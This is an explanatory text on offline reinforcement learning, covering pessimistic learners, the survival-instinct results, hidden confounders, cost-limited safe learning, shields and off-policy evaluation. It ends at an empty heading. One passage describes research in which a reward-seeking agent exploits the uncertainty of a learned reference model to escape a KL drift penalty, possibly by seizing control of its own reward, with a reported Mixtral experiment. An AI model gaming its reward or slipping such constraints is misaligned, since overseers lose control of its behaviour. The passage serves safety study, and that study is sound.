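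In the hospital, all three margins must hold at once and in both directions, so they are a little wider than before. At 95% confidence overall, they are 0.05 for the low dose, 0.15 for the medium and 0.77 for the high. The guarantee limits the loss to about 0.10 if the low dose is really the best, 0.31 if the medium dose is, and 1.55 if the high dose is. The last limit is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. With these wider margins, the learner chooses the low dose.

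Jin and colleagues assume nothing about coverage, only that the data come from the environment in which the policy will act. They show that, when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee than theirs from the same data. The remaining loss comes from missing information about the best policy, so more computation cannot remove it.

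Over long tasks the margins add up. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a discounted version of the bound, in which the margin at step t is weighted by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1 at every step, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 2 × 0.1/0.01 = 20, out of a possible return of 100. The paper also notes that the remaining difficulty is finding margins that are both valid and small. Hoeffding's formula depends on the number of records of each action in each state, so it is no use when almost every camera image is new.

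### Practical forms of caution

Practical methods therefore often build in caution without calculating exact margins.

*Policy constraints* keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new policy often takes actions that were rare in the records. If a policy always gives the same dose, the divergence is the logarithm of one over that dose's share of the file, which is 2.3 for the medium dose and 5.5 for the high dose. These figures would stay the same if the file were a hundred times larger and held 400 high-dose patients, so the constraint can rule out an action even when the hospital has plenty of data on it.

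Levine and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the recorded policy chose actions completely at random. Every action is then well recorded, so offline learning should be easy, but a tight KL constraint forces the new policy to stay nearly random too. A *support* constraint avoids this by forbidding only actions that the recorded policy never or almost never took. In the hospital, a threshold of 1% would exclude the high dose but let the learner give everyone the medium dose.

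*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a training penalty that lowers the value estimates of actions the network currently rates highly and raises those of recorded actions. At the third junction, it would lower the estimate of 20 for the staircase and raise the estimate for going straight until the staircase no longer looked better. It would also lower the estimate for a useful shortcut that nobody had recorded.

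*Implicit Q-learning*, by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. It replaces the maximum in the update with a kind of average over recorded actions that gives more weight to the better ones. Suppose two actions appear equally often in the log for a state, with values of 2 and 10. Their ordinary average is 6. If values above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the average becomes 9.2, close to the value of the better action. The final policy imitates the logged actions, with extra weight on those that turned out well.

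A learner can also fall back on the old policy wherever data are scarce. In a method by Laroche and colleagues, the new policy copies the old probabilities for any action with fewer records than some threshold and gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. With a threshold of 50 patients, the hospital would give the medium dose to 99.6% of patients and the high dose to 0.4%, as before. This also lets the hospital keep collecting high-dose records at the rate its doctors already accepted, though it would need about 25,000 patients to collect another 100.

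### When caution alone produces safe behaviour

Caution can have such a strong effect that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used five offline methods to train about 16,000 agents, many of them on logs in which the rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The tasks included simulated walking and running robots and a robot arm that handles objects.

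The table shows how long the Hopper robot stayed up, on average, when the recorded policy was of medium quality. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. ATAC is a strongly pessimistic method.

| Policy | Average steps per run |
|---|---|
| Recorded policy | 457 |
| Behavioural cloning | 541 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 808 |
| ATAC, all rewards zero | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 999 |
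| ATAC, true rewards × −1 | 998 |

The agents trained on wrong rewards stayed up longest, although none of those rewards encouraged staying up. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a *survival instinct*, a tendency of pessimistic learners to stay among recorded situations for as long as possible. Suppose rewards never fall below −1 and γ is 0.99. Any future within the records is then worth at least −100. If the learner values every unrecorded future at −200, it will prefer to stay within the records whatever the rewards are. Hopper's records end when it falls, so it stays within them by remaining upright.

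This works only if the records end just before the accident. Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each fall from the logs with wrong rewards. Had they left it in, the records would have included falling, and the learner could have stayed within them by lying on the ground. Deleting these steps also explains part of the improvement. With records from a policy that moved at random, ATAC stayed up for 79 steps when trained on the true rewards. After the deletion, it stayed up for 567 steps with the true rewards and 959 with the reversed ones.

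Their theorem states when a learner will behave well despite wrong rewards:

- The records must cover what the best policy would do.
- The method must be pessimistic enough to plan far ahead. Choosing a familiar action now is not sufficient if it leads somewhere unfamiliar later.
- Staying within the records must itself amount to good behaviour. For safety in particular, the records must contain only safe states, and some policy must be able to remain among them.

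Training with wrong rewards also failed in some experiments. Every run of HalfCheetah, a running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so the length of a run in its log had no link to its quality. Policies trained on that log with wrong rewards mostly did no better than an imitation of it. Wrong rewards also gave worse results when the log came from many different policies, because such a log offers many ways to stay within the recorded data, some of them bad. Conservative Q-learning was often not pessimistic enough. On a two-legged walking task with zero rewards, the policy it trained stayed upright for 105 steps, compared with 840 for the recorded policy.

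A factory robot could meet the safety condition if engineers stopped every recorded run before anything dangerous happened, but an intensive-care unit could not. Some patients die whatever treatment they receive, so no policy can keep every patient in the safe states.

### The price in benchmarks

Li and colleagues also measured something close to a price for caution. They took logs from simulated robots that must complete a task while avoiding hazards, deleted every step that had a safety cost, and ran ATAC unchanged. On eight tasks with a simple robot, ATAC kept within the permitted cost in five. The best specialised safety method for each task, which used the full log and knew the cost limit, did so in four. Both kept within it in three tasks, and in those ATAC earned less:

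| Task | ATAC: reward | ATAC: safety cost | Specialised method: reward | Specialised method: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Push a box, easier | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Push a box, harder | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The figures are scaled so that the limit is a cost of 1. ATAC earned 0.13 to 0.15 less reward but had a lower safety cost. Deleting the dangerous records did not guarantee safety, though, and in one of the other tasks ATAC's cost was more than four times the limit.

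The benefit of caution is clearest when cautious methods are compared with others. In tests on Atari games with data from a single policy, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the existing methods did worse than both an online learner and the policy that produced the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning did best. But caution can leave too little room to improve on the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues found that, in many of the robot-arm tasks, behavioural cloning beat offline reinforcement learning with the true rewards, although poor optimisation may also have been responsible.

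Benchmark scores can hide this drawback. An agent that scores well may have learned from the rewards, or it may only have kept to the actions in a favourable log. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark is a poor test of how well the method improves on what people already do.

### Staying close to a model of a trusted policy

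The survival instinct suggests that a learner with a bad reward will still behave acceptably if it stays close to good behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* that this can fail when the agent is capable and the standard of good behaviour is itself a learned model. Chatbot training is an example, because the drift penalty keeps the chatbot close to a reference model that only predicts what people would write.

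An agent that stays close to a good model of a trusted operator can still do things the operator never would. Suppose the operator never switches off a certain alarm. A model trained on a limited record of the operator's actions might give switching it off a probability of one in a thousand, because the record is too short to rule it out. By the usual measure, the model is still an excellent copy. An agent that matches the model exactly will switch off the alarm about once in every thousand opportunities. Its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its KL divergence from the operator is infinite, because the operator never takes that action.

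An agent that seeks high reward can also deliberately exploit the model's uncertainty. The KL penalty measures how strongly the agent's actions indicate that the agent, rather than the model, is choosing them. Making certain an action that the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance adds about 10 bits to the penalty. But the model in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which learns from what it has just seen. After the first few strange actions, it assigns a high probability to more of the same, so further ones add almost nothing to the penalty.

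The proof is another two-worlds argument. For any theory of how the operator behaves, there is a second theory that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the operator does whatever earns the most reward. Both theories fit every record so far equally well, so the data cannot make the second less likely relative to the first. The predictor assigns higher prior probability to theories with shorter descriptions, but the second theory's description is only Δ bits longer, which covers the event, the reward, a target level of reward and a small constant. Its probability is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. If Δ is 20, that factor is about one in a million, and the agent can pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the predictor by a total of about 20 bits. This holds even if the real operator would never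 behave that way.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, it includes more of the simplest events, so the agent has to wait for a new event that takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of a new event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

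The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run and an agent able to find a near-optimal plan. It also matters only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it by seizing control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure, but they tuned a language model, Mixtral, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The original model left some probability on simple behaviours, and the tuned model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

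This does not contradict the survival-instinct results, because the two kinds of learner treat unfamiliar situations in opposite ways. A pessimistic learner treats futures missing from the data as bad and avoids them. A Bayesian imitator cannot reliably predict what the trusted person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to almost any action, and an agent tied to it may choose from that wide range. Offline methods that measure closeness to a learned copy of the behaviour policy could have the same weakness, although small networks controlling simulated robots are unlikely to find elaborate plans.

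Pessimism can avoid unfamiliar actions only when there is a familiar alternative, and in a new situation there may not be one. If timber falls off a lorry in front of a self-driving car and the recorded data contain nothing similar, both braking and swerving are untried in that situation. The lower bounds on their values may be equally poor, and the car then needs another way to choose between them.

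## Bias, gaps and missing accidents in the records

The car facing the fallen timber has no relevant records. Plentiful records can also mislead a learner if they misrepresent what an action does. All four of the hospital's high-dose patients recovered, but doctors may have given that dose only to patients who were already improving and might have recovered on any dose. Four thousand more recoveries among patients chosen the same way would greatly improve the coverage of the high dose but would still be weak evidence that it works.

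### Hidden causes

A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the action and its outcome. If the records include it, the learner can compare patients who were alike in that respect, but it can't do this if nobody wrote the factor down. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) mentions a patient's appearance, which a doctor notices but may not enter in the chart, and road conditions, which affect both how people drive and what happens to them.

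Suppose a larger hospital has given the high dose to 20% of its patients, of whom 90% recovered, and the medium dose to the rest, of whom 70% recovered. At least two possible worlds match these records. In world 1, the doctors chose doses at random, so the recovery rates show what each dose does. In world 2, 20% of patients were already improving, and the doctors gave the high dose to all of them and no one else. The high dose cures 90% of improving patients but only 30% of the others, while the medium dose cures 95% of improving patients and 70% of the others.

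| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries on file, high dose | 90% | 90% |
| Recoveries on file, medium dose | 70% | 70% |
| Recoveries if everyone gets the high dose | 90% | 42% |
| Recoveries if everyone gets the medium dose | 70% | 75% |

The better dose differs between the worlds, but the files are identical, however many patients the hospital adds. Extra records even do some harm. With 10,000 high-dose patients, the Hoeffding margin shrinks to about 0.01, so a pessimistic learner recommends the high dose with great confidence in both worlds. An online learner would avoid this problem because it has no access to the hidden sign of improvement, so the sign cannot influence which patients it gives the high dose. In world 2, its results would soon show that fewer than half of those patients recover.

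Pace and colleagues, who use a similar example, give the name *delphic* uncertainty to the disagreement between worlds that fit the same records, and show that it remains even with unlimited data. Their method trains several models, each with a different assumption about the hidden factor, and lowers the value of actions for which their estimates differ. Here, two models might estimate 90% and 42% for the high dose and 70% and 75% for the medium dose, so nearly all of the penalty would fall on the high dose. The method improved results on a simulated sepsis task and on real health records. However, it can only detect disagreement among the worlds its models represent.

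Another approach is to assume a limit on the hidden factor's influence. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that estimates can be wrong by any amount if there is no limit on how the recorded decisions depend on the hidden factor. Suppose the factor can at most double or halve a patient's chance of getting the high dose, compared with the average patient. The kinds of patients on whom the dose fails are then under-represented by at most a factor of two, so the true failure rate is at most 20%, compared with 10% on file, and the dose cures at least 80%. This assumption excludes world 2, where most patients had no chance of getting the high dose.

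Analysts often set the limit on hidden factors by checking how strongly the recorded factors influence decisions and assuming that the hidden ones are no stronger. They cannot confirm this assumption from the records. The limit also becomes less useful over a sequence of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) points out that a hidden factor can make some recorded sequences exponentially more likely than others. For example, a factor of two at each of ten decisions multiplies to 1,024.

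*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) reports that most earlier guarantees assume "memoryless" hidden factors, meaning roughly that they do not carry over from one decision to the next. This assumption might hold for a gust of wind that hits a drone, but not for a patient's undiagnosed heart disease, which lasts for the whole hospital stay.

### Wrong labels and old records

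Rewards and safety labels can also be wrong. A hospital that counts every discharge as a recovery will record a treatment as successful even if its patients die at home a week later. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this kind of error by relabelling some dangerous runs of simulated robots as safe and highly rewarded. Several methods then earned much less reward and broke safety rules much more often. Wrong rewards did little harm in the survival-instinct experiments, but those logs ended before the robot fell. Staying close to the logged behaviour does not give the same protection when the log includes crashes labelled as successes.

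The records often have no labels, and people find it easier to mark a whole run as bad than to give every moment a safety score. *SafeMIL* (2025) therefore starts with a few runs marked as bad and many unmarked ones, without rewards or safety scores. It learns to score behaviour from these, then imitates the unmarked runs that score well. Across its test tasks, its median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's.

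Even accurate records go out of date. If a resistant strain of the illness spreads, the medium dose may stop working, and the old records will not show it. The hospital could discard old cases, but if only 10 of the 100 medium-dose patients are recent, the 95% margin on their recovery rate grows from 0.12 to 0.39. Records from elsewhere pose a similar problem. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers a policy that learns from confounded records and then acts in a different target domain. It notes that the records alone do not generally determine an action's true effect, so the learner needs further causal assumptions or extra information.

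### When offline reinforcement learning beats copying

Many records come from people or machines that perform poorly. Behavioural cloning copies their mistakes, and a larger file only makes the copy more exact. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* expresses this as a bound for tasks in which the total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

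cloning: (C\* − 1)H + SH/N

cautious offline reinforcement learning: √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N

Here C\* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, H is the effective length of the task, S is the number of states and N is the number of records. As N grows, the second bound shrinks to zero, but the first never falls below (C\* − 1)H.

With perfect records (C\* = 1), no method can beat cloning in general. Offline reinforcement learning can still have an advantage on nearly perfect data when the task has only a few *critical states*, where most actions are bad. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many routes and needs precision only at the doorway. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that many moves in the room are good enough, whereas cloning is trained to reproduce the expert's exact choices. The advantage disappears on a cliff path, where every step is critical.

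A change in starting conditions also favours offline reinforcement learning. If the expert always began in one corner of a maze and the new policy begins in another, C\* rises above 1 even if every recorded move was right. In small grid mazes, cloning did best when the starting points matched, but offline reinforcement learning did much better when they differed.

Testing such claims requires varied data. Fu (2020) introduced *D4RL*, a benchmark with records from hand-written controllers, human demonstrators and mixtures of policies, because earlier benchmarks used only data from partly trained agents. The comparison with cloning used several D4RL tasks and added some robot-arm tasks, where the results were striking. The table shows success rates on equal amounts of data. The noisy data came from a less precise version of the scripted expert and included failed attempts.

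| Robot-arm task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Recorded failures help because they show the learner what happens off the expert's path and sometimes how to get back. Perfect demonstrations contain no such examples, so a policy cloned from them has nothing to copy once it drifts slightly off course.

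These gains require careful tuning. On 11 tasks with expert data, offline reinforcement learning with standard settings did worse than cloning in nine and better in one. After tuning, which used no live trials, it did better than cloning in eight. Someone who runs a standard offline method on good records without tuning it may therefore get a worse policy than cloning would produce.

### Learning under a cost limit

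So far a single reward has measured everything. An engineer who puts safety into the reward must give each violation a price, and if that price is too low, the agent will find violations worth paying for. Researchers often keep the two apart by recording a *cost* at every step, such as 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The learner then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ κ

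where R is the total reward of a run, C is its total cost and κ is the limit. The limit applies to the average. If κ is 10, a policy complies even if one run in a hundred has a cost of 1,000, as long as the other 99 have none.

Liu and colleagues built DSRL, a benchmark for this problem with over 75,000 recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks. In these tasks, robots avoid hazards or keep to speed limits, and cars drive through traffic. The simplest comparison is between cloning all the runs and cloning only those that stayed within the cost limit. Costs in the table are scaled so that the limit is 1.

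| Tasks | All runs: reward | All runs: cost | Safe runs only: reward | Safe runs only: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (robots) | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (robots) | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (cars) | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

On both sets of robot tasks, copying only the safe runs gave the lowest average cost of the seven methods tested, with a moderate loss of reward. It was less reliable on the driving tasks, where its cost averaged 1.20. Cost was well within the limit on two of the driving tasks but more than three times the limit on one with difficult roads and little traffic.

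The methods based on Q-learning tended to be either too risky or too cautious. CPQ, for example, had about ten times the permitted cost on two tasks in which a car-like robot presses buttons. On the driving tasks it had almost no cost but earned no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated costs. A small error in a Q-value rarely matters much in ordinary offline learning, but near a cost limit it can determine whether the learner classes an action as dangerous.

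### Missing accidents

DSRL contains many safety violations because its data comes from agents trained in simulators under both strict and loose limits. Real records usually contain few violations because a careful operator stops the machine before it hits anything. The learner therefore has few examples of what it most needs to avoid.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler consequence, which is that a log can mark a state as safe when an accident is already unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At that speed and 15 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything, so the log marks it as safe, but no action can prevent the crash. Such a state is *infeasible*. If a supervisor always steps in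 with an extra emergency brake that the policy will not have, the log contains infeasible states but not the crashes that would follow without that brake.

#### Fewer violations

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that estimates from the log whether each state is feasible. It seeks reward in feasible states and tries to reduce violations in the others. With the full DSRL data, FOCAL kept within the cost limit on every task they tried. To test what happens when violations become rarer, they kept only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost on three tasks where a robot must run forward without exceeding a speed limit.

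| Robot | Reward, all runs | Reward, lowest-cost 20% | Average cost of the runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81 | 0.46 | 10.5 |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.27 | 18.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.94 | 10.8 |

FOCAL never broke the speed limit in these tests, but two of the three robots lost much of their reward. The smaller amount of data is probably not the main reason, because training on a random quarter of the runs lowered the reward by at most 0.08 on four other data sets, including the one for HalfCheetah. However, Keswani and colleagues did not run that check for Ant or Hopper.

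The experiment is also a mild test, because the remaining data still contained many violations. The permitted cost was 10 per run, and the runs that were kept exceeded it on average. Runs without any violation made up less than 3% of these data sets, too few to train on. The result therefore applies to a learner that has seen fewer violations than usual, and the records of a hospital or an airline may contain far fewer than that.

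FOCAL also does not guarantee safety in every state. On three tasks where violations occurred, it had classified its action as feasible at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before a violation.

#### No violations

Xue and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the training data of 17 DSRL tasks. FISOR, a leading method for learning from mixed data, and behaviour cloning then exceeded the cost limit on all 17. The other four methods were safe on at most three tasks. With nothing labelled unsafe, the methods optimised for reward and treated infeasible states like any others. In their work on the survival instinct, Li and colleagues made a similar deletion but used a more pessimistic method, which Xue and colleagues did not test. It stayed within the limit on five of eight tasks.

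Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, gets the missing knowledge from an engineer's plain-language description of the safety rule. A large language model turns the description into a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to be somewhat cautious, so the program marks states close to a violation as unsafe too. PROCO also learns from the log to predict how the robot will move. It simulates what might happen next from recorded states and keeps the runs that end in a violation. The learner can then work out which recorded states lead to violations.

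FISOR with PROCO was safe on 15 of the 17 tasks. Its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, although the higher figure came from policies that exceeded the safety limit more than tenfold. The data still included 100 unsafe samples per task, which the team kept to check the language model's program. Safety suffered when they left out this check. PROCO also requires someone to describe the danger beforehand, which is easy for a wall or a speed limit but much harder for a drug's unknown side effect.

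#### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Building one normally requires a model of the environment with known probabilities. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build the filter from recorded data instead. From the records, they estimate the probability of every outcome for each action in each state, and use Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin on both sides of the estimate. They then assume the worst-case probabilities within these ranges.

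Suppose a robot has taken a fast turn near a staircase 200 times and fallen twice. At 99% confidence, the margin of error is about 11.5 percentage points, so the chance of a fall could be as high as 12.5%. A shield that requires a 95% chance of staying safe blocks the turn. If the log had 10,000 turns with the same 1% rate of falls, the worst case would be 2.6% and the shield would allow the turn. An unrecorded action could have any probability of causing a fall, so the shield treats it as dangerous if the staircase is within reach.

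Galesloot and colleagues combine this shield with the method of Laroche and colleagues, which uses the old policy for rarely recorded actions. That method is safe only if the old policy is safe, but the shield can also block dangerous actions that the old policy would take. On four small benchmarks, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when there was little data.

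The guarantee requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which moves between states are possible. The shield's calculation also treats each state separately and leaves out the risk the agent has already taken, so the total risk over a journey can exceed the threshold. Unrecorded causes can also invalidate the guarantee. If human operators made the fast turn only on a dry floor and nobody recorded the moisture, 10,000 safe turns would give a narrow margin of error around the wrong probability.

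### Who bears the risk

On one view, offline learning only passes the risk of exploration to whoever gathered the data, because the falls and crashes in the records really happened. This view is most plausible when a developer commissions the records. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* recommends collecting noisy demonstrations where that is easy, for example by running a scripted or cloned policy and storing the results. This is sensible advice for a robot arm that drops plastic cups. In a hospital, deliberately varying the doctors' choices would be live exploration, and it would expose patients to the danger that offline learning is meant to avoid.

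The opposite view is that most records are by-products of work that would have happened anyway. The hospital's doctors treated 1,004 patients because those patients were ill. Training a policy on their charts adds no medical risk, although it raises questions of privacy and consent. The doctors also chose each dose for the patient's benefit, using judgement that a half-trained policy lacks, so their choices were much safer than random ones.

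Sharing data reduces the harm further, even when someone gathers it on purpose. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 trials of a risky movement, each with a 1% chance of injuring someone. Ten laboratories that explore separately can expect 100 injuries in total. If one laboratory runs the trials and shares the data, the expected number falls to 10, though the people injured may get nothing from the result. Simulated accidents like those in DSRL hurt nobody, but they are useful only if the simulator resembles the real system.

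Which view is right depends mainly on whether the dangerous actions would have happened without the demand for data. Both views often apply to the same dataset, but to different parts of it. For example, a car company may learn from crashes in ordinary traffic, which would have happened anyway, and also pay test drivers to brake late on a closed track.

Learning from offline data can also postpone some of the risk. Careful operators protect the people around them by avoiding accidents, but their records then lack the data needed to learn where danger begins. If the trained policy goes beyond that point, its first users suffer the accident that the operators avoided.

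## Judging a policy before it has been used

Developers want to find a policy's failures before its first users do. They would normally test a policy by running it and adding up the rewards, but if live trials are too dangerous for training, they are usually too dangerous for testing as well. Holding back some of the records for testing doesn't solve the problem, because a patient's record shows only what happened after the dose the patient received, not what would have happened if the policy had chosen a different one. Held-back data can test an image classifier because the right label for a photograph is the same whatever the classifier answers.

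The alternative is *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well a new policy would do from data that another policy produced.

### Importance sampling

The oldest method gives extra weight to records that the new policy would have produced more often than the old one did. Let τ be one complete record, such as a patient's whole course of treatment, and R(τ) its return. Under a policy π, the probability of this record is

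P_π(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Under the behaviour policy β, the formula is the same with β in place of π. The expected return of the new policy is the sum of P_π(τ)R(τ) over all possible records. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_β(τ) gives

J(π) = Σ P_β(τ) × w(τ) × R(τ), where w(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_β(τ)

This is now an average over records that the old policy produces, and those are the ones on file. The environment's own probabilities appear above and below the line in w, so they cancel:

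w(τ) = π(a₀ | s₀)/β(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × …

An analyst can therefore evaluate the policy by multiplying each return by its weight and averaging the results, without knowing how patients respond to drugs.

To evaluate a policy of always giving the medium dose, importance sampling gives each medium-dose patient in the hospital's file a weight of 1 ÷ (100/1,004) = 10.04 and everyone else a weight of 0. With 70 recoveries, the estimate is 70 × 10.04 / 1,004 = 0.70, which matches the 70% recovery rate among the medium-dose patients. For the high dose, the weight is 251 and the estimate is 100%, based on only four patients. Importance sampling does not lower an estimate to account for such a small sample.

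Policies for longer treatments are much harder to evaluate. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions between two treatments, the doctors choose each treatment with probability one half, and the new policy never chooses at random. The policy agrees with the recorded choice half the time at each step, and a single disagreement gives the record a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 records match the new policy at all ten steps, and gives the same count for a policy that agrees 90% of the time at each step.

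| Decisions per patient | Matching records, 50% agreement | Matching records, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 313 | 5,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,487 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,216 |

With ten decisions per patient and 50% agreement at each, the file of 10,000 patients is worth about as much as a study of ten patients. With twenty decisions, about 99 files in 100 contain no match and give an estimate of zero. In the remaining file, a single matching patient has a weight of about a million, so if that patient recovers, the estimated recovery rate is 105, or 10,500%. Statisticians call this method "unbiased" because the average over many such files is correct, but that doesn't make the estimate from the hospital's single file accurate.

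The last column shows that evaluation works best for policies that change little, which are also the ones with the least room for improvement.

*Weighted* importance sampling helps somewhat by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Suppose 14 of 10,000 patients happen to match the policy over ten decisions, each with a weight of 1,024, and 10 of them recover. The plain estimate is 10 × 1,024 / 10,000 = 1.02, an impossible recovery rate. The weighted estimate is 10/14, or 71%. This method introduces some bias in small samples, which disappears as records accumulate.

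*Per-decision* importance sampling uses the fact that later choices cannot affect an earlier reward. A record helps to estimate the reward at the third decision if it matches the policy on just the first three choices, as 1,250 of the 10,000 records do. The method helps little when the main reward is survival, because that reward comes at the end. Levine and colleagues report that even with both refinements, the estimates vary too much to be useful in many practical problems.

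### Adding a model

Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the records and run the new policy inside it. A record is then useful even if it matches the new policy at only one step. In the twenty-decision example, about 5,000 patients at each step received the treatment that the new policy would have chosen, and the model joins these steps into complete courses of treatment.

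Simulating patients with a learned model relies on the Markov assumption. If a drug slowly damages the kidneys and the state leaves out kidney function, the damage never builds up in the simulated patients. The model also has to extrapolate the effects of actions missing from the data. *Fitted Q-evaluation* needs no explicit model. It repeats the Q-learning update with the new policy's action in place of the highest-valued one, but it has similar weaknesses.

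An analyst can get a rough margin of error for a model's estimate by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new dataset at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, refitting the model, and measuring how much the estimate varies over many draws. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) found that this needed far less data than importance sampling, though its guarantees are only approximate. If the state leaves out kidney function, every refitted model has the same fault, so the margin can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

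The *doubly robust* estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of patients recover on the medium dose. Among the hundred on file, 70 did, so the prediction was 10 recoveries too high. Each of these patients has a weight of 10.04, and the correction is

−10 × 10.04 / 1,004 = −0.10

which brings the estimate down to 70%. Levine and colleagues explain that the estimate is unbiased if the analyst either knows the behaviour policy or has a correct model. Over twenty decisions, however, most records stop matching after one or two, so the correction does little for the later ones and the estimate depends mostly on the model.

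### Lower bounds

A hospital would want a figure that the new policy's performance is very likely to exceed, as well as a best guess, so that it can compare that figure with current practice. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to calculate such a figure from importance-weighted returns.

The main obstacle is that a few weights can be enormous. One test with a simulated car climbing a hill used 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality has a margin proportional to the largest possible value, so at 95% confidence it gave a lower bound of −5.8 million for a quantity that cannot be negative.

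Thomas and colleagues lowered every weighted return above a chosen threshold to that threshold. This can only reduce the average, so any valid lower bound on the reduced average is also valid for the true one. Lowering the threshold narrows the margin but discards more real reward. They used a twentieth of the records to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound. In the car example, the best threshold was about 100 and the lower bound was 0.154.

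The bound also stays valid when the new policy takes actions that nobody recorded. Importance sampling in effect gives such actions a return of zero, the worst possible value on this scale, so it underestimates the policy. A dose that no doctor ever gave would get an estimate of zero, which protects patients but is not evidence that the dose fails.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. Thomas and colleagues tested a new policy for choosing web advertisements in a simulator built from a large company's real traffic. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 advertisements and the new one earned 0.086, an improvement of 12%. The lower bound on the new policy's performance reached 0.077, just above the old policy's result, with 2 million recorded users, and 0.0803 with 5 million. The company's site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million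 records in a week or two. By comparison, the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV covers about 65,000 patients.

The website's software can also log the probability with which it chose each advertisement. Doctors do not record the probability that they would have chosen another dose, so analysts must estimate it. If the true probability is 50% at each of ten decisions and the estimate is 45%, the weight of a matching record is (0.50/0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 times too large. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimates are wrong or if an unrecorded factor influenced the doctors' choices.

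Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) assumes that similar states and actions have similar values. In the paper's comparison, its bound rose well above zero, while Thomas and colleagues' bound stayed close to zero at every sample size. Like the safe-exploration proofs, the paper's bound would fail for a drug that suddenly becomes toxic.

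### The AI Clinician

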